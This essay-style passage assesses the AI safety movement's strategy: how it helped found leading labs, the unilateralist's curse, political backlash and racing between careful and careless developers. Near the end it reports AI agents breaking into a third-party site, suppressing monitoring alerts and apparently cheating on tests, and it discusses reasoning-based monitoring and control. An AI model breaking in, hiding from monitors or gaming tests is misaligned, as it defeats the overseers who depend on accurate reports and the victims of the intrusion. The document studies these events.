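DeepMind came first, founded in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, already thought that AI might cause human extinction. He and another founder, Demis Hassabis, met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference run by the institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. MIRI now calls for an international ban on the kind of research that DeepMind does. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent much of his fortune on reducing AI risk, also invested in DeepMind.

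Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared what would happen if Google alone controlled the technology. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, granted OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left, partly over safety, and started Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded partly to address the dangers of an earlier company, and each added a competitor. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to catch up.

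The usual defence is that others would have built the same systems. Google started its own deep-learning team in 2011, and Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer in 2017. Many investors wanted to back AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Worried founders may also have made the industry more careful, since DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic hired safety researchers early and published some of the first safety frameworks.

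This defence is plausible, but if the founders and their backers together raised the risk by a tenth, offsetting the harm would take about a hundred campaigns, each with the same expected effect as the one in the worked example. An introduction at a non-profit's conference may also have helped to start one of the world's leading AI companies, which is evidence against the pessimistic argument that small groups change nothing.

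Most small groups today could not start a frontier developer, but they can speed one up by accident. A test of dangerous abilities gives engineers a score to improve, and a striking graph of progress may attract investors as well as regulators. Safety research can also make a product more useful. Paul Christiano and his colleagues developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems safer, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Christiano has defended the work, partly by arguing that it sped up the industry only slightly.

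Todd (2026) notes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that only thousands of people work full-time on reducing the dangers of AI, while more than 100,000 are speeding it up. A few more people who accidentally speed it up would therefore add little by comparison. Todd also warns that every measure he recommends could easily make things worse. He prefers work that people who disagree about the larger strategy would still see as helpful, or at least harmless. Developing better tests for misaligned behaviour would meet that standard more easily than founding another company to win the race responsibly.

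### When one group can decide for everyone

Some harmful actions can happen because one person decides to take them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several well-meaning people can each take the same step without the others' consent. Each estimates the step's value, some estimates are too high, and the person with the highest estimate acts. The step is then more likely to happen than it should be, even if the average estimate is correct.

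Suppose several groups have each found a way to hide a computing cluster from inspectors, and each is considering publishing it. Publication would help inspectors but help cheats more, so its true value is −1. Each group's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1. The chance that a given group avoids such an error is about 0.841, so with N groups the chance that at least one publishes is

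1 − 0.841^N

This is 16% for one group, 50% for four and 82% for ten. The curse therefore gets worse as a movement grows, even if its new members judge as well as the old ones.

Groups can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence and voting. If they cannot communicate, each should ask what it would believe if it knew that its estimate was the highest. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a member of a group of four should act only if its estimate exceeds 1, rather than zero. As a precedent in science, they describe how American microbiologists in 1974 paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together, then agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the next year.

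The unilateralist's curse can work in reverse if any one group can block a plan. If ten safety groups each had enough influence to block a compromise on federal AI law, the group most pessimistic about it would decide for all ten.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage such people, and a rule of deferring to the majority would discourage them further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may historically have done more good than harm, though they suspect that people remember the successes better. They also suggest that the rule need not have stopped Ellsberg if the imagined vote included outsiders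 and many of them favoured the leak.

Both sides can be right about different actions. The Nightingale researchers acted alone when they traced OpenAI's agents across a public wiki, but other people could check their work, and they could have withdrawn a mistaken accusation, which nobody can do with a published method for evading inspectors. A group has most reason to consult others when an action is irreversible and several groups could have taken it already but have not. This need arises less often when a group lobbies for a law, because a majority of legislators has to agree.

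### Backlash

A campaign can also provoke opponents who were not paying attention. The super PAC network Leading the Future and the federal attacks on state AI laws both followed the first state bills on catastrophic risk. Some members of the Trump administration came to treat AI safety itself as a pretext for companies that wanted to use regulation to eliminate their competitors.

The possible damage is easy to underestimate because one backlash can undo several victories. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a new state law by 2 percentage points, but also raises the chance that Congress cancels three existing laws by 1 point. If all four laws are equally useful, the campaign gains an expected 0.02 of a law and loses 0.03, for a net loss of 0.01.

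But an industry with plans worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have resisted any rule that threatened those plans, whoever proposed it. Campaigners who avoided every proposal that could annoy an AI company would have very few proposals left. The backlash has also not stopped the first three state laws or won a federal ban on new ones, and it may have helped safety groups find donors.

Violence and party politics are harder to excuse. After attackers targeted Sam Altman with Molotov cocktails, one reader of *Have we already lost?* (2026) worried that the public would blame AI safety groups with no connection to the attack. The reader also feared that one American party would become firmly pro-AI before the 2028 primaries. Public anger could also produce the wrong laws. Most voters who distrust AI worry about jobs and electricity, and a county ban on data centres would do little about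 a misaligned system in the next county. Small groups can't control any of this, but they can condemn violence and keep sponsors from both parties on their bills.

### Slowing the careful company first

Pressure works best on companies that listen. That could make the least careful developer more likely to reach a dangerous level of AI first.

Suppose two developers are racing to build the same AI system. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the careful one wins and 15% if the careless one does. The careful developer has a 60% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15%, or 9%. A campaign then persuades only the careful developer to slow down, which lowers that developer's chance of winning to 50%. If nothing else changes, the overall risk rises to 10%. To bring it back to 9%, the slower pace would have to cut the careful developer's own risk from 5% to 3%.

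Investors can strengthen the effect. A developer needs vast sums for chips, and its investors may move their money to a rival if safety rules keep a finished model off the market. Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short.

One weakness of this argument is that any company can regard itself as the careful one, which gives each of them a convenient reason to continue. Another is that caution has not obviously made Anthropic fall behind its competitors. According to *Have we already lost?*, people widely believed in 2024 that Anthropic lagged behind OpenAI, but by early 2026 they considered its best models competitive, although it still had less computing power. If customers prefer reliable products, some safety work pays for itself.

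The objection also applies much more to some kinds of pressure than others. A boycott of one company slows only that company. A law that covers every frontier developer in a country slows them all, although foreign rivals may gain. Some free methods make models safer without slowing any developer, such as the one-sentence addition to training instructions that Anthropic adopted.

Voluntary promises can also do harm by persuading legislators that companies are already dealing with the problem. If a safety framework delays a binding law by two years and the company then weakens the framework, critics may have been better off without it. But three states turned the frameworks into legal duties, which is some evidence in defence of the promises.

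### The dispute over whether it is already too late

In early 2026 an AI safety researcher who had helped write the original proposal for safety frameworks publicly asked whether the movement had already lost, meaning that catastrophe had become likely and the movement could no longer do anything about it. Around 2024, many in the movement had hoped to gain time through conditional promises from companies, use moderately capable AI systems to do safety research, and turn the results into technical and political solutions. Since then, companies had weakened their promises, progress had become fast enough that AI might do all programming by 2028, and the most ambitious safety research had produced no breakthrough. The American government had become hostile. Anthropic also employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, which left the movement with little independence.

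*Have we already lost?* nevertheless answered no. Its reasons for hope included widespread public distrust of AI companies, the survival of government safety institutes, and the fact that almost nobody in the industry wants to die. Real examples of danger had begun to replace abstract arguments. European governments seemed more willing to oppose the United States than they had been two years earlier. Improvised methods of controlling AI had also kept working on more capable models than some people expected.

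Later events have weakened the last of these reasons. The researcher wrote that models were poor at acting covertly, that their written reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and that nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage a laboratory's processes. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face and suppressed monitoring alerts, and Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on tests, not pursuing a lasting plan of their own, so their behaviour was not quite the failure the researcher had in mind. The same incidents strengthened the argument from concrete examples, since legislators and attorneys general acted on them within weeks.

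Some readers disputed the question itself. One objected that the movement could lose influence without AI going badly, because governments or other actors might still steer it well. Another thought it an exaggeration to say that the movement did not exist outside Anthropic, given how many other organisations there are. A third found the claim plausible for technical research but false for policy, public opinion and forecasting. Technical research is harder for outsiders, because much of the worrying behaviour appears only in large models and companies may already have made the same discoveries without publishing them.

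Another sceptic argued that year that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety movement. Films had already made rogue AI familiar, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968 to *The Matrix* in 1999. Companies had commercial reasons to make their models reliable and to study how they work. The Australian government, which was considering a safety institute, talked mostly about deepfakes and jobs, so it might have acted anyway.

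Defenders listed what the movement had built, including outside testing organisations, better-staffed government institutes and training programmes for researchers. Another participant fairly objected that these are intermediate steps and do not show that the risk fell. One defender replied that AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is true, but it also means that nobody can yet use disasters alone to tell a movement with a large effect from one with no effect.

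Records of particular decisions are more informative. Safety frameworks, for example, began as a small group's proposal and later became compulsory. Commercial interest alone would probably not have produced a public promise to stop training, or a law on catastrophes that had never happened. The sceptic's case is stronger for research that makes products more reliable, because companies would have paid for much of it themselves.

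The movement's defenders and critics have to discount benefits and harms in the same way. Someone who excuses the founding of DeepMind by saying that Google would have built similar systems a year later must also ask whether another group would have proposed safety frameworks a year later. A critic who blames the movement for starting the race between AI companies cannot also claim that it never influenced them.
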